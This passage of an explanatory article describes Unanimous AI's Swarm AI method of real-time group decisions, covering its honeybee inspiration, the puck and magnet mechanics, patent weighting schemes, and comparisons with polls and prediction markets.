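# Swarm AI: Unanimous AI's method for answering questions with real-time human groups

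## The honeybee model and Rosenberg's first papers

Swarm AI lets a group of people online answer a question together in real time. Every participant sees the same question on screen, with up to six possible answers arranged around a disc called the puck. Each person uses a magnet icon to pull the puck toward the answer they prefer. Everyone pulls at once and watches the puck respond, and anyone can change sides or pull harder at any time. The group usually has 60 seconds to bring the puck to an answer, which becomes the group's answer. If the puck has not settled by then, there is no answer. In one session that Rosenberg (2016) describes in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I.*, 90 people used this method to decide what the top priority of the US Congress should be.

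Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who earlier founded the virtual reality company Immersion, started Unanimous AI in 2014 to develop the method. He calls a group linked in this way an artificial swarm intelligence. His papers shorten this to ASI, which elsewhere usually means artificial superintelligence.

### From UNUM to Thinkscape

The earliest document is a provisional patent application of 26 March 2014 on a "groupwise collaborative consciousness". The full application, *Methods And Systems for Real-time Closed-loop Collaborative Intelligence* (Rosenberg, 2015), followed a year later and already described the arrangement that the later platforms kept. Each device repeatedly sends a server a "user intent vector", the direction in which its user wants the pointer to move. The server combines these into a "group intent vector" and sends the result back to every screen, and users adjust their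 pulls in response, which makes the system a closed loop. Some of the claims went further than the products did. One covers spelling out an answer by picking letters or words in turn, and another covers awarding points to users whose pull aligns with the group's.

Three short papers followed in 2015. The first went to the Collective Intelligence conference in Santa Clara in June. According to Unanimous AI's press release *"Human Swarms" Unleash the Collective Intelligence of Online Groups* (2015), the company presented a test on that year's Oscars there. *Human Swarms, a real-time method for collective intelligence* (Rosenberg, 2015) followed in July as a two-page paper in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Life in York. In the abstract, Rosenberg calls the platform UNUM and the process "social swarming". Unanimous AI's *Publications* page lists the third paper, on human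 swarming and parallel distributed intelligence, under an IEEE workshop on blending swarms with humans.

The platform's name varied at first. Rosenberg (2015), a July essay titled *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence*, calls it UNU in most of the text but UNUM in the note inviting people to test it. Unanimous AI's *The Case for Swarm A.I.™ technology*, another early essay, shows a UNU session from 2014 and compares the experience to an old-time "spirit board". The 2016 paper, given at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), uses UNU for the platform and artificial swarm intelligence for the idea. By 2019 the platform was called Swarm.

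Rosenberg concedes in *Collective Superintelligence* (2025) that the puck worked best for narrow tasks such as estimates, forecasts and multiple choice. In 2023 the company turned to conversation. Its Hyperchat AI engine and Thinkscape platform split a large group into small chat rooms and use language-model agents to carry points between them. In 2026 Unanimous AI still offers Swarm alongside these products, and its latest listed paper is about forecasting with AI agents.

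### How a honeybee swarm picks a nest

When a honeybee colony divides in spring, the queen leaves with thousands of workers. The swarm settles in a cluster, and several hundred scouts search the surrounding area for a cavity to live in. Together the scouts may examine a dozen or more sites.

A scout that finds a promising cavity inspects it, then flies back and advertises it with a waggle dance. She runs repeatedly across the surface of the cluster at an angle that indicates the direction of the site. Scouts dance more strongly for better sites. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, filmed scouts dancing for a 40-litre nest box, which bees like, and a 15-litre one, which they only accept. In one swarm, a dance for the large box contained 37.5 waggle runs on average, against 14.2 for the small one. The dancers for the large box danced for longer (85 seconds against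 46) and produced runs at a faster rate.

Other scouts follow a dancer, apparently choosing her at random, then fly out and judge the site for themselves. Those who like it come back and dance too, so support for a good site builds on itself. But each scout gradually loses enthusiasm for her site and eventually stops visiting it, so a site that attracts no new recruits loses all its support. Slow recruitment to a mediocre site keeps it available as an option while the search for a better one continues.

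Scouts also suppress support for rival sites, a process called cross-inhibition. Seeley and Buhrman inferred it from their counts. When they spoiled the better of two boxes by enlarging its entrance, scouts deserted it and the number at the other box rose sharply. They suspected that the two groups of scouts had been competing for the same dance followers. Later work found a more direct mechanism, in which a scout committed to one site gives a "stop signal" to a bee dancing for another. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a dancer that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, report that scouts aim these signals mainly at dancers for competing sites.

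The contest ends when enough scouts have committed to one site to form a quorum, even if others have not. According to List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), dances and visits concentrate on one popular site until the swarm moves there.

### The figure of 80%

Rosenberg writes that bees reach the optimal decision "more than 80% of the time" and credits the figure to *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), a book by the biologist Thomas Seeley. *Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, a company white paper by Rosenberg and Willcox (2019), repeats the figure. In the controlled field trial with a matching result, run by Seeley and Buhrman, four of five swarms (exactly 80%) chose the best site.

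Seeley and Buhrman ran their trials on Appledore Island in Maine, which is nearly treeless and so offers bees few natural cavities. They made each swarm by shaking about 7,500 workers from a hive and giving them their caged queen, then set out five nest boxes, a good one of 40 litres and four mediocre ones of 15. They moved the good box to a different position for each trial, and the people counting scouts did not know which box it was. In the first trial, the scouts found all four mediocre boxes before the good one, but the swarm still chose the good one. In the fourth, the swarm settled on a mediocre box because scouts visiting the good one hardly danced, which Seeley and Buhrman could not explain.

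If the swarms had picked at random, the chance of exactly four successes in five would have been 0.0064, so the bees were clearly doing better than chance. But five trials are too few for the precision that "more than 80%" suggests. An exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from about 28% to over 99%.

"Optimal" here means the box that bees prefer. The experimenters ranked the boxes by preferences they had established in preliminary tests with four other swarms. They did not measure how colonies fared in the different boxes, though they thought it safe to assume that the preferences were adaptive. Older experiments point the same way, but they offered swarms only two sites of very different quality. Honeybee swarms, then, usually pick the site bees prefer, but the percentage is a weak basis for predicting how often any other kind of swarm will be right.

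### The equations for brains and bees

Rosenberg justifies the honeybee model partly by comparing swarms to brains. He argues that both consist of many simple units that gather noisy evidence in parallel, compete to support different alternatives, and commit when one alternative has enough support. To support this comparison, Rosenberg and Willcox present two mathematical models side by side.

The brain model is by Marius Usher and James McClelland, who published it in 2001. In the form given in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018), cut down to two options A and B, the equation for A is

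$$dx_A = (S_A - k\,x_A - w\,x_B)\,dt + c\,dW_A$$

with a mirror image for B. Here $x_A$ is the activity of the group of neurons that favours A, $x_B$ is the activity of the group that favours B, and $dx_A$ is the change in $x_A$ over a short time $dt$. $S_A$ is the incoming evidence for A. The leak rate $k$ sets how fast activity drains away without fresh evidence, and $w$ sets how strongly activity for B pushes A down. The last term is noise: $dW_A$ is a random jolt and $c$ its size. The brain decides when one group reaches a threshold or, if time runs out first, in favour of whichever group is more active.

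The leak matters most for the comparison with the puck. *Modeling and Optimization of Human-machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2019) uses a step-by-step version in which activity loses a tenth of its value at each step. Without noise or rivals, a group that stops receiving evidence loses more than half its activity in seven steps, so old support fades unless something renews it.

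For the bees, Pais and colleagues use the following equation, shown without its noise term:

$$\frac{dy_A}{dt} = \gamma_A y_U - \alpha_A y_A + \rho_A y_A y_U - \sigma_B y_A y_B$$

The shares of scouts committed to sites A and B are $y_A$ and $y_B$, and $y_U = 1 - y_A - y_B$ is the share still uncommitted. The left-hand side is the rate at which A's share changes. Uncommitted scouts discover A on their own at rate $\gamma_A$, and committed scouts abandon it at rate $\alpha_A$. Dancers recruit uncommitted scouts to A at rate $\rho_A$. Scouts from B use stop signals on A's dancers at rate $\sigma_B$, which returns those dancers to the uncommitted pool. If $v$ is the quality of a site, the model sets discovery and recruitment equal to $v$ and abandonment to $1/v$, so scouts give up on poor sites sooner. The stop-signal rate $\sigma$ is the same for every site. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site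 selection process in honeybees* (2016) extends the equation to any number of sites by summing the inhibition from all rival sites.

Both equations have a leak and a term by which support for B reduces support for A, which is the resemblance Rosenberg has in mind. But in the bee equation, the inhibition depends on the product of $y_A$ and $y_B$, because a stop signal requires bees from the two camps to meet. Unlike the brain equation above, the bee equation also has a recruitment term, by which supporters recruit others from a limited pool.

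Cross-inhibition earns its place when two sites are equally good. Pais and colleagues give the stop-signal rate above which the swarm breaks such a tie and picks one site at random:

$$\sigma^* = \frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}$$

The critical rate is about 3.6 for two sites of quality 2 and about 0.9 for two sites of quality 5. A swarm with a stop-signal rate of 2 would therefore choose quickly between two good sites but stay deadlocked between two poor ones. This deadlock is useful because some scouts remain uncommitted and may still find a better site.

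### What Rosenberg took from the bees

Robot swarms usually imitate how flocks of birds and schools of fish move through complex surroundings. Rosenberg models his human swarms "less after the motions of flocks and schools" and more on how honeybees decide, because bees show that a decentralised group in nature can make an intelligent choice. That reason is sensible when the task is to pick one option from a list. Birds and fish still appear in his writing as illustrations. The July 2015 essay describes starlings making hairpin turns in high winds, and slime moulds finding the shortest way through a maze. Fish became a working model only with the later chat products. Rosenberg likens their overlapping chat rooms to the way each fish senses its near neighbours, so that a change of direction spreads through the whole school. The puck's course combines many individual pulls, so it arguably looks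 more like a flock settling on a heading than a cluster of dancing bees.

Rosenberg takes four features from the bees, which are continuous signalling, support that fades unless it is kept up, mutual suppression and a point at which the group commits. Some of these match the bees' behaviour much more closely than others.

The largest difference between honeybee swarms and human swarms is in the evidence their members have. A scout bee inspects a nest site before she dances for it, even if another bee's dance sent her there. The computer model of List and colleagues, summarised in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* (2009), suggests that bees must assess sites independently instead of blindly following the dances, although they also need the dances to reach agreement. Participants in a human swarm have no time to inspect anything. Willcox, Rosenberg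 and Domnauer (2020), in *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, recorded 250 answers from ten groups and found that a group took 18.8 seconds on average to answer. People can recall and reconsider in that time, but the only new information on the screen is what the others are doing.

A session is still more than copying, because people arrive with knowledge they acquired separately. In the same study, their first pulls did not differ significantly from answers they had already given alone in a survey. Most of the independent part of the process happens before the puck moves. After that, the session is closer to the bees' dancing without their scouting, and 44% of the participants switched at least once, usually toward the middle of the group's opinion. The questions were matters of opinion, such as how important algebra is to a high school education, so the study could not measure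 whether switching made anyone more accurate.

Signal strength is a closer match. A participant pulls harder by keeping the magnet near the edge of the puck, much as a scout dances longer for a better site. Willcox and colleagues add that the software infers each person's conviction from his or her movements and adjusts the magnet's strength accordingly. But the scout's dance reflects a cavity she has just examined, while the participant's pull reflects how sure he or she feels, so a confident participant pulls just as hard when wrong.

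Rosenberg and Willcox present the moving puck as an imitation of the leak in the bee equation. As the puck drifts away from a participant's magnet, the magnet's pull weakens, so the participant has to keep following the puck to keep any influence. In the equation, scouts abandon poor sites faster than good ones, so the leak itself helps to sort the options. But a participant's pull on the puck fades when they stop moving the mouse, regardless of how good their answer is. The design is useful for keeping people attentive, though any sorting by quality has to come from the participants.

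In Rosenberg's version of the stop signal, a pull toward one answer also holds the puck back from competing ones. This resembles the brain equation more than the bee equation, because a stop signal takes a dancing bee out of the contest and makes her available to another site, whereas a participant on the losing side can keep pulling until the session ends. A pull toward one answer also does not necessarily oppose all the others. When six answers are evenly spaced around the puck, a pull toward one also moves it partly toward the two beside it.

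The two processes resemble each other even less in how they end. A bee swarm commits when enough scouts back one site, while the platform registers an answer when the puck reaches it, which depends on how hard people pull as well as how many do. Bees also take far longer. In the first trial on Appledore, the scouts found their first box at 8:43 in the morning, and the swarm took off for the best one at 16:50. Those hours let the bees hold out between mediocre sites until a good one turned up. A deadlocked human swarm has no better answer to wait for, because the options are on the board before the puck appears. If it is still deadlocked after 60 seconds, Rosenberg and Willcox advise rewording the question and asking again.

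## How the puck, the magnets and the server produce an answer

Most of the public detail about how the platform works comes from patents. *Dynamic systems for optimization of real-time collaborative intelligence* (Rosenberg, 2018), filed in February 2016, gives the fullest account. Patents can include designs that the company may never have built, and Rosenberg introduces many features with "in some embodiments". The general course of a session in the patent matches the company's published studies, but the exact settings may differ from those of any version that people used.

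### One session from question to answer

The options, six at most, appear at the corners of a hexagon with the puck at its centre. Rosenberg settled on six because of research on "choice overload", which suggests that too many options make people less willing to choose and less satisfied afterwards. In many versions one of the six is "Bad Question", so that the group can reject a question it finds pointless.

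A countdown of 3, 2, 1 appears, then the word "GO", and a 60-second clock starts. Rosenberg wants the time pressure to make people use their gut instincts. When a participant moves the mouse close to the puck, the cursor turns into a magnet. The magnet's direction and distance from the puck set the direction and strength of that participant's user intent vector.

The server then repeats a short loop:

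1. Collect the current user intent vector $u_i$ from each participant $i$.
2. Multiply each vector by that participant's weight $w_i$, add the results together, and add any restoring force $r$ that draws the puck back toward the centre. The total is the group intent vector, $g = \sum_i w_i u_i + r$.
3. Treat $g$ as a force on a puck with simulated mass $m$ and damping $c$, and work out its new velocity and position after a short time $\Delta t$: $v \leftarrow v + \frac{g - cv}{m}\,\Delta t$, then $x \leftarrow x + v\,\Delta t$.
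4. Send the new position to every screen.
5. If one option has stayed inside the centre of the puck for 3 to 5 seconds, stop and record it as the answer. If the 60 seconds are over, stop without an answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Rosenberg specifies the puck's mass and damping but no equation of motion, and step 3 is the simplest equation that contains both. The mass makes the puck slow to start and reverse, while the damping stops it from coasting. In one version the server raises both as the group grows, which keeps a large group from flinging the puck across the board. The person asking the question could also choose an "ice" mode, in which the puck slides almost freely, or a "heavy" mode, in which it takes most of the group to move it.

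In the 2018 patent, the server sends out 60 position updates a second. *Human Swarms amplify accuracy in Honesty Detection* (Rosenberg, 2017) gives a time-step of 200 milliseconds for participants' input, so people could change their pull five times a second. The two figures may describe different parts or versions of the system.

### Keeping hold of the puck

A magnet's pull weakens as the puck moves away from it, and according to Willcox and colleagues, a magnet touching the rim exerts no force. Participants on both sides therefore have to keep moving their magnets. When the puck heads for an option, that option's supporters have their magnets in front of the puck and must move them back before it hits them. Their opponents have their magnets behind the puck and must chase it.

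In the touchscreen version described in the 2018 patent, a swipe pulls at full force for about half a second, then the pull fades over 3 to 5 seconds, so the participant still has to stay active by swiping repeatedly.

A pull toward one option can also hold the puck back from others, which is Rosenberg's counterpart to cross-inhibition in bees. The strength of this effect depends on the layout. With the puck at the centre, a full pull toward one corner acts at half strength toward each of the two neighbouring corners, at half strength against each of the next two, and at full strength against the corner directly opposite. A participant pulling toward A therefore works against the option opposite A but partly helps the options beside it, even if he or she dislikes them all equally.

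People can also block an option without supporting another, by aiming their magnets at the gap between two options or moving them to pull directly against the puck's motion.

### Why the middle option has an advantage

The layout can also decide a contest that should be a tie, a problem Rosenberg calls positional bias. Suppose a group splits equally among three neighbouring options, at 10, 12 and 2 o'clock, and everyone pulls at full strength. The puck should stay where it is because no option is ahead, but it moves towards 12 o'clock.

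Let $F$ be the force that the whole group would exert if everyone pulled at full strength in the same direction. Each faction then pulls with a force of $F/3$. The sideways parts of the two outer pulls cancel, but each of these pulls is 60 degrees from vertical, so half its strength points upward. The total upward force is

$$\frac{F}{3} + 2 \cdot \frac{F}{3}\cos 60^\circ = \frac{2F}{3}$$

The puck starts toward the middle option with two-thirds of the force a unanimous group would apply. Once it rises above the outer options, their supporters begin to pull it back, but their combined backward pull is weaker than the middle faction's pull until the puck reaches the middle option.

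Rosenberg's remedy is a restoring force toward the centre of the board. It is zero at the centre and grows steadily with distance, up to a maximum of 16% of $F$. He chose a low value so that participants would barely notice it. The puck now stalls where the middle faction's pull equals the backward part of the outer pulls plus the restoring force:

$$\frac{F}{3} = 2 \cdot \frac{F}{3}\sin A + 0.16F$$

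Here $A$ is the angle below the horizontal at which the outer factions pull. The solution is $\sin A = 0.26$, so $A$ is about 15 degrees. The puck then stays still until somebody changes sides or pulls in a different direction.

This corrects only part of the bias. At 15 degrees, the puck has covered about 73% of the distance from the centre to the middle option and is more than three times as close to that option as to either of the others. Rosenberg's ideal is for the puck to stall at nearly equal distances from all three options.

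The middle option still needs fewer supporters than an outer one. If the rest of the group splits evenly between the other two options, the middle one can win with about 44%, while an outer one needs about 55%. Without the restoring force, the figures would be 33% and 49%. These figures apply if everyone pulls straight toward their preferred option. In practice, Rosenberg writes, people who want to stop the puck swing their magnets round for more leverage, which reduces the bias further.

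He also argues that four factions cause no bias on a hexagon, because four options always form two opposite pairs. That is true only when the two unused corners are opposite each other. If the four options are at 8, 10, 12 and 2 o'clock, the pulls toward 8 and 2 cancel, but the pulls toward 10 and 12 move the puck toward the gap between them. The mistake matters because in one version the server counts the factions and turns the correction off when there are four.

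### From a majority to a supermajority

A stronger restoring force changes how many people it takes to win. Without one, 51 people can drag the puck away from 49 who are pulling the opposite way. In what Rosenberg calls gravity mode, which the person asking the question could select from a menu, the restoring force rises to 35% of $F$ at a distance of 200 pixels from the centre and then stays there. If 100 people at full pull split between two opposite options, with $n$ on the larger side, that side wins only if

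$$n - (100 - n) > 35$$

This requires $n$ to be more than 67.5, so at least 68 people are needed. With a 67 to 33 split, the puck stops short and time runs out unless someone gives way.

In general, when the two options are opposite each other, a restoring force equal to a share $\rho$ of the maximum requires a majority of more than $(1+\rho)/2$. Rosenberg also gives an example in which 80 people out of 100 must agree, which would take a restoring force of about 60%. He argues that a higher threshold makes the group negotiate and prevents decisions based on chance fluctuations. However, more questions will then end in deadlock.

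By the same formula, the mild 16% correction for positional bias raises the majority needed for an answer to 58%, so a group split 55 to 45 would fail to reach one. The version that counts factions avoids this by applying no correction when there are only two.

The threshold also depends on the layout. In gravity mode, about 63 people out of 100 are enough if the two options are next to each other, because the losing side then pulls partly in the same direction as the winning side.

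When some participants are idle, an even larger share of the rest must agree, because $F$ counts everyone in the group whether or not they are pulling. If only 60 of the 100 pull, the restoring force can still match the pull of 35 people, and 48 of the 60 have to agree. Rosenberg's "smart gravity" addresses this by scaling the restoring force to the total strength of the pulls at that moment, regardless of their direction. With 60 people pulling, 41 would be enough.

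### What the AI does

In the patents, the "AI" in Swarm AI is mainly software that runs the loop and sets how much each person's pull counts. It does not need any information about the question. The simplest version gives everyone the same weight. Rosenberg has described at least two ways of weighting people unequally, with opposite effects.

The earlier weighting scheme rewards agreement with the group. In Rosenberg's 2015 application, participants could earn points for pulling in the same direction as the group, and these points could serve as weights. In the 2018 patent, this became a "synchronicity" value. The server repeatedly compares each user intent vector with the group intent vector and gives a score of +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It can average these scores over a participant's last five or fifty questions. Participants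 gain or lose influence depending on whether their past scores are high or low.

Rosenberg compares this to a neural network that strengthens some connections and weakens others. But a network trained on labelled examples adjusts its connections to reduce its errors against known answers, while the synchronicity score measures agreement with the group, which may be wrong. Someone who correctly resists a mistaken majority therefore scores badly and has less influence on the next question.

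The later scheme is in Rosenberg (2017), in *Methods and systems for modifying user influence during a collaborative session*, a patent application that temporarily weakens people who switch options. Rosenberg treats switching as a sign of low conviction. He treats switching toward the option that the puck is already approaching as a sign of social influence, and so penalises it more heavily. In the example he gives, the participant's pull drops at once and then recovers steadily:

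| Direction of the switch | Drop in pull | Recovery time | Loss, in seconds of full pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puck's motion | 30% | 4 seconds | 0.6 |
| Puck has no clear direction | 25% | 3 seconds | about 0.4 |
| Against the puck's motion | 20% | 2 seconds | 0.2 |

The last column is half the drop multiplied by the recovery time. In an 18.8-second session, the average length in Willcox and colleagues' study, the heaviest of these penalties for a single switch removes only about 3% of a person's possible pull. People who switch repeatedly can have a larger drop and a slower recovery.

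To apply the penalty, the server must work out which option each person supports. It draws a wedge around the direction of each option and checks which wedge the person's pull falls into. Each wedge starts 28 degrees wide. It narrows toward 20 degrees as the puck moves away from the option and widens to as much as 60 degrees as the puck approaches, because people aim less precisely at a nearby target. A switch counts only if the person stays in the new wedge for a set time, between 250 and 750 milliseconds, so sweeping past an option on the way to another doesn't count. At the start, the six wedges cover less than half the circle, and the server can record pulls in the gaps between them as attempts to block an option.

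The two schemes conflict most clearly when someone gives up a losing option and joins the leading one. The move improves that person's synchronicity under the first scheme, which may give them more weight in later questions, but the second scheme immediately cuts their pull by 30%. A system could use both, since one works across sessions and the other within a session, but they make different assumptions about what a useful participant does. The method also depends on people switching, because a group in which nobody did would often deadlock.

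The 2017 application classes people who never switch as "entrenched", those who switch two to four times as "flexible", and those who switch five times or more as "fickle". In some versions, flexible people earn the most points, even though every switch temporarily weakens their pull.

A third mechanism in the application affects everyone equally. The puck starts out heavy and becomes lighter during the session, so people have less effect while they are still making up their minds. Rosenberg writes that this improved accuracy but gives no figures with the claim.

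The US patent office granted the application in July 2019 as Rosenberg's patent of the same title, but that does not establish that the platform used these percentages. The best evidence that it used something similar is in *Enhancing Group Social Perceptiveness through a Swarm-based Decision-Making Platform*, where Askay, Metcalf and colleagues write that the software weights entrenched, flexible and fickle participants differently. They do not give the weights, and Willcox and colleagues give no formula for their conviction-based adjustment. Unanimous AI's *What is Swarm AI technology?* mentions "back-end processing using neural-networks" without explaining what the networks do. The weighting in the deployed platform may therefore not be public. Without these details, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a group's answer comes from its members' interaction and how much from the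 software's adjustments.

### What participants see of each other

The published accounts differ on whether participants can see one another's magnets. Rosenberg's 2017 paper on honesty detection states that they see only the puck and their own magnet, and Askay and colleagues report the same for their sessions. Willcox and colleagues wrote in 2020 that each person's pull "is visible to other users".

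The first account is more likely to be right, at least for the sessions up to 2019, because both papers that give it state it explicitly and explain the choice. Rosenberg wanted to reduce social influence. Askay and colleagues wanted people to respond to the puck, which moves more slowly and subtly than the magnets, instead of conforming to wherever the magnets gathered.

Much of the confusion probably comes from the illustrations, which usually show every magnet around the puck. Rosenberg warns that participants did not have this view. The 2018 patent likewise describes a live screen that shows one magnet and a replay, at two to five times the original speed, that shows everyone's. Willcox and colleagues make their remark while describing such an illustration and do not mention a change to the interface. They may mean only that others can see a pull's effect on the puck, although a later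 version could have shown the magnets themselves.

With the magnets hidden, the puck shows only the net result of all the pulls. Two people pulling together while 98 do nothing produce the same force as 51 people pulling against 49. A participant who sees the puck slow down has to decide whether to compromise without knowing how many people support each option. But everyone can see which option the puck is approaching, so some herding is still possible.

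Early versions also let participants communicate in other ways. The 2018 patent describes a text chat window and possibly a voice channel, both open while the puck is moving. Askay and colleagues discouraged their teams from communicating during the test.

A later patent, *Amplified collective intelligence in large populations using deadbands and networked sub-groups*, replaces the puck with a different procedure for making estimates and controls more strictly what people see. Each participant first gives an estimate alone. The software then marks a "deadband", a range of forbidden answers around that estimate, and shows other people's answers only after the participant has moved to an answer outside it.

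## How swarming differs from polls, markets and averages

Most ways of combining people's judgments don't need everyone to be online at the same time. In a plurality vote, each person picks one option, and the option with the most votes wins even if it falls short of a majority. In an averaged estimate, each person gives a number, and the organiser takes the mean or median. Both methods rely on the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a combination of many separate judgments is often more accurate than most of the individual ones. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, an experiment with 1,000 questions, uses the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest.

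In a confidence-weighted poll, people also report how sure they are. An option's score is the total confidence of the people who chose it, so a few confident people can outweigh a larger number of unsure ones.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and costs 60 cents. Someone who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. The price therefore serves as the market's estimate of the probability.

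| Method | What a person submits | What they see of others | Timing | Weighting | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | One choice | Nothing before the count | Separate answers | Equal | The most popular option, or a tie |
| Averaged estimate | One number | Nothing | Separate answers | Equal, though a median limits the effect of extreme answers | A number |
| Confidence-weighted poll | An answer and a confidence rating | Nothing | Separate answers | By stated confidence | The option with the highest total, or a weighted average |
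| Prediction market | Offers to buy or sell | The price | One trade after another, often for months | By money staked | A price that serves as a probability |
| Swarm | A pull that can change direction and strength | The puck's motion | Everyone at once, for up to 60 seconds | By strength of pull and the software's adjustments | One option or a deadlock, with a score for agreement |

Rosenberg and Willcox call the score in the last row "Brainpower" and treat it as the swarm's confidence in its answer. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how quickly the group converges and how closely its members' pulls align. A deadlock scores 0, and most answers score between 0.65 and 0.95.

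They also insist that swarming is different from statistical aggregation, yet when a question calls for a precise number they finish with a weighted average. The options on the board are then ranges, and the software refines the swarm's choice with the formula

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\sum_i F_i^2\, v_i}{\sum_i F_i^2}$$

where $F_i$ is the total pull toward range $i$ during the session and $v_i$ is the midpoint of that range. In one example, a group of radiologists split between a 0–5% and a 5–25% chance of pneumonia, and the formula gave 11.1%. If nobody pulled toward any other range, the higher range received about 1.5 times as much pull as the lower one. Without the squares, the estimate would have been about 10%.

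### Rosenberg's case against polls

The argument for swarming over polling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Polls collect answers from people in isolation and report a central tendency, such as the average or the most popular choice.
2. People are poor at reporting how strongly they hold a view, but they reveal it by how they behave when others are pulling too.
3. People who can react to one another can also compromise.
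4. A group that interacts in real time therefore converges on a better answer.

The first premise is true of simple polls. In his July 2015 essay, Rosenberg adds that polls are "polarizing" because they highlight differences without helping people find common ground. But some older methods let people respond to each other. In the Delphi method, which dates from the early 1950s, participants exchange written answers through an organiser and then revise their own.

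Rosenberg and Willcox support the second premise with research showing that people use rating scales differently, so two people who give the same number may not feel equally strongly. The Swarm software instead tracks each person's pull every 250 milliseconds. Those movements presumably reflect attention and skill with a mouse as well as conviction. Even a perfect measure of conviction would improve accuracy only if confident people were more often right. Becker (2018) reviews the research in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and notes that, on either/or questions, confident people seem to be right more often only when the majority is already correct.

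Compromise makes most sense when people want different things or when the options lie on a scale. If the question is which of two teams will win, there is no middle answer to choose. The conclusion also uses "better" to mean both easier to agree on and more accurate, but the answer a group can best agree on may not be the correct one.

Rosenberg and Willcox illustrate the argument with a swarm of 87 Republican voters who predicted their party's 2016 presidential nominee. Marco Rubio started with slightly more support than his rivals, but the swarm settled on Donald Trump within 20 seconds. CNN's prediction market had given Rubio a 33% chance, Ted Cruz 30% and Trump 28%. Trump became the nominee, as the swarm predicted, but one result can't show that 28% was a bad estimate.

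### Ten people and two options

Suppose that six people favour A and four favour B, with the two options on opposite sides of the puck. A's supporters are unsure and pull at 0.4 of full strength each, while B's supporters pull at 0.9. The total pulls are

$$A: 6 \times 0.4 = 2.4 \qquad B: 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$$

A vote picks A by six to four, but the puck moves toward B with a net pull of 1.2. If people reported their confidence accurately, a confidence-weighted poll would produce the same totals and also pick B, so swarming would have no advantage over that poll here.

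These sums leave out the server's adjustments. If the server applied the mild restoring force from the 2018 patent, the puck could stall before reaching B. That force rises to 16% of the group's full pull, which is 1.6 for ten people and more than the net pull of 1.2. Now suppose two of A's supporters see where the puck is heading and switch to B, still pulling at 0.4. If there is no penalty for switching, A's total falls to 1.6 and B's rises to 4.4, leaving a net pull of 2.8, which is enough to move the puck to B.

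A single-round poll can't reproduce that switch, so the closest alternative to a swarm is a confidence-weighted poll with a second round, in which people can revise their answers after seeing the first results. The switch helps the group if B's supporters are confident because they know more, but if they are confident and wrong, the swarm ends up with a worse answer than a simple vote.

### What people do when they can switch

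The 2020 study by Willcox and colleagues describes switching in the most detail. Ten groups, with 238 participants in total, rated the importance of 25 school subjects from 1 to 5, first in a survey and then as swarms. Participants spent about 80% of the time pulling for their first choice. Those who switched mostly moved either one step toward the group's median or all the way to it.

The final answers differed significantly from the mean of the first pulls. Willcox and colleagues take this as a sign that swarming is more complex than averaging. But a group whose members move toward the median will also end up away from the mean whenever the two differ. The study did not test whether the swarms had settled on the median, which a survey can find without any interaction.

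Ratings also rose by 0.7 points on average between the survey and the end of the session. After correcting for this general rise, Willcox and colleagues still found significant differences on 11 of the 25 subjects, far more than the expected one or so by chance. They attribute the differences to interaction, because people's first pulls on the same interface had matched their survey answers. This makes the interface an unlikely cause, but people may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. To separate the effect of interaction from that of extra time, the study would have needed a group that reconsidered without seeing the puck respond to others.

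### Finding the option that pays the most

A question about preferences can have a best answer if the experimenters define one beforehand. In *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* (2018), Rosenberg and Willcox used cash payouts to define one. They divided 170 people into seven groups and asked each group to choose among three fruits. Each participant received between 0 and 25 cents, depending on which fruit the group chose. The two halves of a group had different payouts, and people knew only their own. The "social optimum" was the fruit with the highest total payout. Over 100 questions, the swarms found it 82% of the time, against about 60% for three voting methods.

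One of their examples shows why votes can fail here. The averages assume that the two halves are the same size:

| | Apple | Orange | Grape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the group | 20¢ | 5¢ | 0¢ |
| Second half of the group | 5¢ | 15¢ | 10¢ |
| Average payout | 12.5¢ | 10¢ | 5¢ |

Apple is the optimum, but a plurality vote ties between apple and orange. A Borda count, which gives points by rank, picks orange because nobody ranks it last. A Condorcet vote, which compares the fruits in pairs, also picks orange because it beats grape and the other two pairs tie. None of these methods shows that the first half of the group cares more about getting apple than the second half does about getting orange.

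Rosenberg and Willcox calculated the voting results from the payout tables instead of having people vote. They counted a tie between two options as half a success if one was the optimum. A plurality vote found the optimum outright on only 35% of the questions and tied on another 55%, for a score of 62.5%. Condorcet scored 60.3% and Borda 58.3%. A deadlocked swarm got another 60 seconds, and real voters might also have broken some of their ties if they had been allowed a second round.

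The study did not test a vote that takes strength of preference into account. If everyone reported their payouts honestly, adding them up would by definition find the optimum. People might exaggerate to get their favourite fruit, but they could do the same in a swarm by pulling at full strength for a small gain. The 82% therefore suggests that people with less to gain often eased off or gave way. This is good evidence that swarms can register strength of preference, but much weaker evidence about how well they answer factual questions, because participants already knew exactly what each option was worth to them.

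### Independence and herding

The main objection to swarming is that the wisdom of crowds depends on independence, which participants lose once they start reacting to the moving puck. James Surowiecki, whose 2004 book popularised the idea of the wisdom of crowds, set four conditions for a wise crowd. *Human Swarm Problem Solving*, a book chapter comparing human and animal groups, lists them as diverse opinions, independent contributions, decentralised work and an effective way of combining the results.

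The value of diversity follows from an identity. If $N$ people give estimates $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$, and the true value is $\theta$, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

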